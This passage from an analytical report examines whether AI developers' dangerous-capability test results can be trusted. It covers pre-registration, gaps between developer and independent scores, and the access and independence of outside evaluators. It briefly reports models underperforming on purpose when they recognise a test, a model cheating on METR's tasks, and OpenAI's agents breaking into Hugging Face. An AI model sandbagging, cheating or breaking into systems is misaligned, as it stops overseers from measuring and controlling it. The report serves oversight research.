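
Special hardware could go further. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program and files they used. The developer could load its secret model and the tester its secret tasks, and both would learn only the score, though they would have to trust the processor's maker. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically the result of a calculation without revealing its inputs, would remove much of the need for that trust. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so it is poorly suited to large models on long tasks.

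These methods prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, so the adjudicator still has to judge whether the test was any good.

### Whether AI moves too fast for registration

Developers could object that by the time everyone agrees on a plan, there will be a new model and the old test will be too easy. Registration can indeed make projects take longer and cause researchers more stress, as *Reproducibility* (2025) acknowledges, even though it calls for AI publications to require registration.

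However, most of a plan can carry over from one model to the next. A developer that tests each model against the same cyber threshold can file the harness, scoring rule and decision rule once, then add a new fingerprint and fresh tasks for each release. According to Carro and colleagues, the AI Security Institute, whose lightest tests take only a few days, has said it uses pre-registration to work faster while maintaining quality.

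Plans can also change. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to design the protocol first and, if they refine it between runs, to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. An adjudicator could give full weight to results from the final protocol on unseen tasks and treat the earlier runs as pilots.

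Fresh tasks are harder to supply. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of an AI writing product, applied the rule that developers could not tune the system on the formal test set after seeing it and then present that set as independent evidence. Applying the same rule to tests of dangerous capabilities would use up tasks quickly, and experts need time to write good ones in fields like biology.

GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests asking the developer to predict its model's results on new kinds of test, for which nobody yet knows a sensible threshold. An administrator picks the tests and prevents the developer from running them before it predicts. If the predictions are poor, the regulator can demand more thorough testing. This is quick and shows whether the developer understands its model. But a developer that predicts a low score and then controls the elicitation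 can make its prediction come true, so someone else should run the tests.

A more serious drawback of the strict rule is that it excludes evidence nobody planned to collect. No one had registered a plan to find out whether OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face, and an adjudicator that ignored the break-in for that reason would discard some of the best evidence it had. Requiring registration makes more sense for a claim that a model is below a threshold, since the developer can get that result by putting too little effort into the test. For a claim that the model is above the threshold, an attack that works again in front of witnesses is enough.

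## How far developers' results differ from independent ones

Counting only registered results would exclude nearly all of today's evidence, which is worth doing only if developers' ordinary results are badly wrong. One way to check is to compare a developer's score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same test. Researchers have done this for results that companies want to be high, such as science and mathematics scores, but there is hardly anything to compare for results that companies want to be low.

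### Science questions

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, compared the accuracy that developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own results. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The reported scores ranged from 2.8 points above Epoch's, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to 2.7 points below, for Mistral Large. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

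The comparison could have missed a small bias. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Excluding that score leaves seven self-reported scores, six of which were higher than Epoch's. The average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence that developers' scores have a slight upward bias, too small to matter for most decisions.

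Multiple-choice tests leave little room for a developer's choices to change the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that developers' scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, match independent ones, even though groups run it with different prompts and different settings for how random the model's answers are.

The gap was larger in a broader comparison. In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an outside tester who had run the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), according to SPAR, the research fellowship behind the project. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

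The 5-point figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* says a language model did much of the matching, including some judgements about whether two testers had used the same method. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and the project's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

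Developers' scores could average 5 points higher than outside ones without any exaggeration. Most of the outside scores in Donahue's sources come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model with the same setup. A developer that has spent weeks fitting a harness to its own model should get a higher score.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a much larger lead on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the o3 model scored over 25% internally in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it could use a lot of computing power on each problem. Epoch's own result for the released model, published on 18 April 2025, was about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

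*Nobody's Perfect*, a trade-press account, gives Epoch's possible explanations for why its result differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch also concluded that the version OpenAI tested had more computing power than the one on sale.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A model that scored 25% on 180 problems solved 45 of them. If the later set contained all the earlier problems, a model that solved those 45 and failed everything else would still have scored 15.5% (45/290). The rest of the gap would have to come from the model version, the amount of computing, the harness or luck.

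Epoch's 10% was more useful to a customer who bought o3 in April 2025. An adjudicator might have learned more from OpenAI's 25%, because it shows what a version of the model could do for someone willing to spend heavily. If FrontierMath had tested a dangerous ability, the independent score alone would have understated what OpenAI already had in-house.

OpenAI also had a stake in the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. The public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced o3's record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check compliance with a verbal agreement,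 but there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it.

Epoch's funding from OpenAI makes its 10% score more credible, by the reasoning about admissions against interest, because Epoch published the score even though it embarrassed OpenAI.

### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and each model is rated based on these votes. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The site did not require either company to publish the scores of the variants it dropped.

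If all 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by luck, each score has about a 97.4% chance of being less than 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all 27 are below that level is 0.974^27, or about 50%. So the best score is above that level about half the time, and on average it is about 2 standard deviations above the mean, even though that variant is no better than the others.

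To see the effect in points on the site, Singh and her co-authors submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies and chose the one with the highest score, that score would be about 21 points too high.

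Arena's *Our response* disputes how much this matters. The site's operators point out that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits noise when it picks the highest of many scores. The operators' better argument is that users keep voting after the release, and the developer's choice doesn't bias the new votes. If as many votes come in after the choice as before it, an overrating of 21 points falls to about 10. Arena estimates the overrating at 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as votes accumulate.

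Arena also criticised a simulation in which Singh and her co-authors estimated much larger gains, because they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Many of its authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so the study shows that developers could select a lucky score, but it doesn't show how much they gained.

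Arena's operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that a company can still look at all the scores before deciding which model to release. Arena later said that any developer may test several variants. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

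New votes can correct a chatbot's rating after its release because the public can use the model, but an error in a test for dangerous capabilities stays uncorrected if nobody repeats the test after the release. If each run of such a test had a standard error of 5 points, a developer that published only the lowest of 27 runs would understate its model's success rate by about 10 points.

### One model, one day, two scores

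Gaps much larger than any of these can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. In September 2026 the foundation ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for all developers' models, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing the earlier material. Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when reasoning effort was set to "none". The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

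OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game again from the start. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

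Reporters then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many people, and TNW's own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is several times the average gap Donahue found between developers' scores and outsiders' scores. A difference between a developer's score and an independent one therefore can't show bias unless both tests used the same harness or someone has measured the harness's effect.

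ARC Prize's common setup is a sensible way to compare models. But a danger threshold usually concerns what somebody could do with the model, and an attacker would use whatever features OpenAI sells. The 99.9% score would therefore be more relevant to a danger threshold, even though its harness relies on OpenAI's own features.

OpenAI had a good commercial reason to find out why its model did badly at puzzle games. It would have had much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and an adjudicator would then have received an unexplained low score like the 13.3%.

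### How an honest low score can mislead

In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer reported a 30% success rate against a threshold of 45%. Suppose the developer gave the model one attempt at each task. If the model has a 30% chance of success on every attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so somebody who lets it try ten times will succeed about 97% of the time. The developer's report is accurate, but the model would far exceed the threshold with ten attempts at each task.

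The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each task is equally hard for the model. As in the earlier example of a model with a 20% success rate, extra attempts help less if the successes are concentrated on certain tasks:

| How the model gets 30% on one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 97% |
| 50% chance on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 83% |
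| Always solves 30% of the tasks, never solves the rest | 30% |

Real models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that extra attempts eventually stopped helping much. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that repeated attempts would never solve as many as 70% of the problems, even with runs from many models pooled. Those models are now old, but the levelling-off is a good reason not to apply the 97% to every test. Developers can run each task ten times to find out which row describes their model, and they should report the result.

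Extra attempts also help only if the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but someone with ten different plans for making a toxin may have no safe way to tell which is correct. If they pick one at random, they are back to a 30% chance. The number of attempts in a danger test should therefore depend on how easily a real attacker could check the results and how much a failed attempt would set the attacker back, for example by alerting the defenders.

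Even the 30% in the bottom row isn't necessarily the maximum, because other kinds of elicitation may let the model solve tasks it currently never solves.

### What outsiders find in danger reports

Reviewers of developers' reports on dangerous capabilities have mostly checked what the reports disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three models were tested on versions of the same test of practical virology knowledge. Only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, but it left out human experts' scores. Gemini and o3 were tested on an early version with slightly different questions. A reader of all three reports would struggle to tell which model did best, or whether the differences exceeded chance.

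An uplift trial measures danger more directly by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Anthropic's trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside grading makes the result more credible, but with groups this small, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

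Multiple-choice tests have become less useful as models have improved. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in biology, well above human experts. Such tests can no longer support a claim that a model is harmless. A developer that wants to make this claim has to rely on harder tasks or expert opinion, and both leave more room for its own judgement.

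In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests of whether models can work autonomously. He thought the tests no longer distinguished between models and that Anthropic was relying on general impressions. He also read the biology results as showing that Opus 5 was slightly better at virology than the more tightly restricted Mythos 5, and he questioned Anthropic's reasons for treating Opus 5 as less dangerous.

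None of these reviewers repeated a test for dangerous capabilities with more elicitation, so although they can show that a low score might be too low, they can't say by how much.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the CB-2 level

Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5 shows how little outside evidence there can be for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, the company's two levels of chemical and biological danger. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a new weapon.

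Anthropic based this finding largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from three weeks earlier. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had made a similar comparison in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

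| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's finding on CB-2 | Comparison or degree of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Below | A much less clear judgement than for earlier models |
| Opus 5 | July | Below | No more risk than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Below | Held with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Below | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |

When a finding rests on a comparison with an earlier finding, any error in the earlier one carries over. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June report that covers Mythos 5, Anthropic also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This statement was against Anthropic's interest and suggests that the model may not have been far below the level. Repeated comparisons can also hide a gradual rise. If capability rises 4 points from each model to the next, each step may look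 modest, but the fourth model is 12 points above the first.

Anthropic also sets the threshold its models are judged against. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to its policy. An adjudicator should check whether the models in the table were judged against the same definition of the threshold.

#### Looking for outside confirmation

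Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, but doesn't say what Frontier Design tested. METR (2026) examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not set out to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. The summary of Anthropic's report mentions external testing only for AI research. Frontier Design may have tested for chemical or biological danger, but the public summaries don't show that anyone outside the company confirmed the CB-2 finding.

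*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, is the closest thing to confirmation. It agrees with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. The reviewers read the evidence Anthropic had published but did not test the model themselves, so they can vouch for the reasoning but not the results.

The reviewers were concerned that the finding depended heavily on the opinions of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that only three of them had assessed chemical weapons. They also noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risk, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers.

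The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one task, designing RNA sequences. People got up to two or three hours. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. Those tokens would cost about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more safeguards. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. At the specialist wages they quote, $150 to $250 an hour, two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. They asked Anthropic to report how the score changed with more computing, which would show whether the model had reached its limit.

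Anthropic's finding may well be right. Sceptical outsiders agreed with its conclusion about a very similar model, and Anthropic had been fairly open about its doubts. But an adjudicator would still be relying on an interested party's tests, experts and threshold. In the earlier example with invented rates, a finding of "below" from a developer that wanted that result lowered the probability of danger only from 30% to 21%.

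### What the comparisons leave unmeasured

When companies want a high score, the results they report average about 1 point above independent ones on GPQA and about 5 points above across a more mixed set of benchmarks, in the available comparisons. Nobody knows how much of this gap comes from bias and how much from better harnesses. There is no comparable average for results that companies want to be low. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows that developers sometimes report danger, but not how often they miss it.

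The close agreement on GPQA doesn't show that developers' results on danger tests would also match independent ones. An outsider can buy access to a released model and repeat GPQA within days, so a developer could be caught exaggerating its score. Danger tests often need private tasks and a version of the model without safeguards, which outsiders usually can't get. A developer also wants a high GPQA score and will try hard to get one, while an outsider can reproduce it with a simple prompt. On a danger test, the likely fault is that the developer doesn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and repeating a multiple-choice exam doesn't test for that.

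Even when a developer and an outsider agree on the result of a test for dangerous capabilities, both may have used a weak harness. A skilled tester's result may also be unusable, as METR said of all its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). A study of developers' bias therefore has to look for the highest score anyone can get on uncontaminated tasks, instead of assuming the outsider's score is correct.

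#### A study that could settle it

The developer and an independent team would test the same frozen model, without safeguards, on the same unseen tasks measuring dangerous capabilities. They would have equal budgets for elicitation, and each would submit its score before seeing the other's. Then they would swap harnesses and run the tasks again. If the developer's score rose to the independent team's original level, the gap would have come from the harness. The researchers could then ask why the developer had chosen a weaker one.

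Researchers comparing developers' results with independent ones would also need to separate a developer's lack of skill at elicitation from a lack of motivation. They could prepare two equally difficult sets of tasks and decide at random, before any elicitation, which set would count towards the threshold and which the developer could use in its marketing. Skill should affect both scores equally, so if developers did worse on the threshold set across many models, their stake in the result would be the likely reason. An independent team would also have to test the models on both sets, so that a poor effort by the developer didn't clear a dangerous model.

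A manageable number of comparisons would be enough to detect bias. With a standard error of 5 points on each score, detecting an average bias of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 16 comparisons if the bias were always the same, or about 47 if it varied between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points. Four developers, each with four models tested in three areas of danger, would supply 48 comparisons.

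Until someone runs such a study, researchers could use public records to compare each developer's pre-release scores on benchmarks for dangerous abilities with the best results anyone later got from the same version of the model. The framework by Reuel and colleagues would help, because it already links benchmarks to categories of risk and labels each score by whether the developer, a third party or both together produced it. Later testers would have better tools, so the comparison would overstate how much the developer could have found at the time. It would still show how often a model that scored below the threshold before release later scored above it.

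## How independent outside testers are, and what they are allowed to see

To check a developer's results fairly, an outside team needs the same model, time and budget as the developer. Outside testers rarely get these, and many depend on the developer in some way. An outside test therefore doesn't obviously deserve more weight than a self-report.

It helps to judge testers' independence separately from their access, meaning what they can see and use, such as the model's hidden reasoning, the developer's own logs or a version of the model without safeguards. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription can be independent of OpenAI but can't find out what its models do when the safeguards are off. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic can see far more, but their employer also promotes Anthropic's tools.

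A tester can design a test and still depend on others to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of the Kenyan researchers running a model themselves. In the twelve African projects the paper examines, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding and model access were at most partly independent.

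### What ties testers to developers

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the result. These terms rule out paying for a favorable finding, but a tester who wants another contract may still feel pressure to please the company. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare this risk to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud in Enron's accounts.

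A tester that takes no money from developers can still depend on them. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models. According to KPBS, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. A developer that dislikes a report can leave the tester out of the next round of testing.

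Individual testers also have ties to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people with the right skills often come from AI companies and may hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR disclosed that it works in a building that also hosts AI company employees, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff.

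A strict ban on ties to developers would leave few testers. KPBS quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Anyone expert enough to test these models has probably worked with the people who build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also proposes standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

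Testers may also lean towards alarming results. Apollo's stated goal includes preventing the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks, and a frightening finding brings attention to whoever made it. Evaluation organisations would gain work from laws that require outside evaluation. Staff at METR, Apollo and the research lab Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for much more auditing. Nobody has measured whether these interests outweigh the wish to keep developers happy.

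### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. The contract also treats anything a tester learns by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester that found that such a model exceeded a danger threshold would need permission to say so, and if OpenAI then decided not to release the model, the finding could stay secret. Another excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential.

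OpenAI describes its review of outside testers' reports as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo and others. The published terms don't show how often it has refused. The refusal rate matters because a developer that can block reports can bias the published record even when every tester is honest. Suppose many outside teams each test the same model on 25 tasks, the model's true success rate is 45%, and the developer approves only reports with scores below 45%. Each team's score has a standard error of about 10 points, so the published scores will average about 37%.

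An adjudicator can partly guard against this by asking each tester to list every evaluation it has finished for the developer, published or not, though the developer would have to waive confidentiality for the list.

### The rules evaluators have proposed

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have enough access to the model, which means at least being able to send it open-ended queries and ideally being able to examine its internals. It also calls for enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

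Testers who adopt AEF-1 answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. The answers let readers see the limits of a poor test, but don't make the test better.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, asks for more:

- **Independence.** A developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.
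- **Several evaluators.** Developers should let evaluators say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- **Publication.** Redactions should be time-limited and confined to protecting things like security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board directly.
- **Protection from retaliation.** This includes funding that continues after an unflattering report.
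- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

OpenAI's 2025 terms meet the letter's condition on payment, but they include a general right to approve publication, which goes well beyond time-limited redaction. If Accenture's other business with Anthropic is significant, it seems to conflict with the letter's first condition.

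Koivula and Tlaie propose cutting the financial tie between developers and assessors by having developers pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

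The contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggested is small by the industry's current standards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, or 4 to 20 times the suggested contribution, so developers can evidently afford a pooled fund. But a fund wouldn't make METR less dependent on developers, because METR relies on them for access rather than fees. A legal right of access would do more to reduce that dependence.

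### How limited access lowers a score

OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to the AEF-1 disclosure that KPBS describes, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

With so little time, a tester may have to use a harness it hasn't adapted to the model. If a tool crashes during a task, the tester has to choose between repairing it and starting the next task. A small computing budget limits the number and length of attempts. If the developer supplies only the public version, safeguards may block the answers the test is meant to measure.

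Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research (2026) gives this as a reason for evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. OpenAI let several outside organisations read its models' reasoning during tests of GPT-5, partly so that they could spot a model underperforming on purpose, which a tester who sees only the final answers could mistake for inability.

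Nearly all these limits lower a score, so a short, underfunded independent test can mislead about as much as a self-report. In the earlier example with invented rates, the adjudicator starts with a 30% probability that a model is above the threshold. Suppose a rushed but neutral tester detects only half of the models above it and wrongly says "above" for 5% of those below.

| Who reports | Probability that the model is above, after "below" | Probability that the model is above, after "above" |
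|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester with enough time | 4.5% | 79% |
| Neutral tester in a hurry | 18% | 81% |
| Developer that wants a low finding | 21% | 77% |

When an outside tester has had too little time, its finding that a model is below a capability threshold is hardly more reassuring than the same finding from the developer. But if the tester finds that the model is above the threshold, that result is as good as anyone's, because a lack of time rarely makes a model look more capable than it is.

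An adjudicator shouldn't simply average an outside score with a developer's. If both testers used sound tasks but may have done too little elicitation, which lowers scores, the higher score is probably closer to the model's true ability. However, chance may also have raised the higher score. If two equally good tests each have a standard error of 5 points, the higher score will be about 3 points too high on average, so the adjudicator should allow for that.

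#### Three results from one tester

An outside tester's scoring choices can also change the result, whatever its access or funding. In June 2026 METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

As a simpler example of how much scoring can matter, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 without cheating, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under the 45% threshold used earlier, the model is cleared only if cheating counts as failure.

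METR considered none of these figures usable, but publishing all three was more helpful than publishing one, because readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring rule. A neutral tester has less reason than a developer to publish only the most convenient figure, but it still has to choose a scoring rule, and two neutral testers could choose different ones.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

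An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who has nearly the same access inside a developer as an employee. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to taking on such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would too. The two companies have since acted differently.

#### Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

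Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The published terms may therefore partly result from bargaining and publicity, and a developer could offer worse terms next time.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR fits the financial part fairly well, but it needs Anthropic's systems to do its work, so it isn't operationally independent in the ordinary sense.

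Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a regulator chooses a bank's examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

METR's rights don't extend to Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Its review is the most relevant to whether a Claude model has crossed the CB-2 level, but it comes with the weakest publication rights in Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights afterwards.

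#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, with access that is not comparable to an employee's.

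| Tester | Control over publication | What the tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with listed exceptions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | Material for a narrowly defined review |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Selected models, training records and staff |
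| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives readers some basis for inferring that what OpenAI withheld was unfavorable. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a more serious limit, because a model is still internal when decisions are made before its release. OpenAI's board committee on safety will get the unredacted report, and an adjudicator should ask for it too.

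Goodfire differs in that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Owners who might one day sell a tester to the company it tests have an interest in that company much like a shareholder's.

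Critics mostly object to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

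Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent inquiry wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes largely match those that Transluce and Apollo have published themselves.

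The new arrangements may be less useful for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than the argument over them suggests. OpenAI's first assessments test whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. They could reveal that a model is hiding its abilities, but none mainly measures how well a model can attack a network or help someone make a weapon.

### Testing what the developer claims

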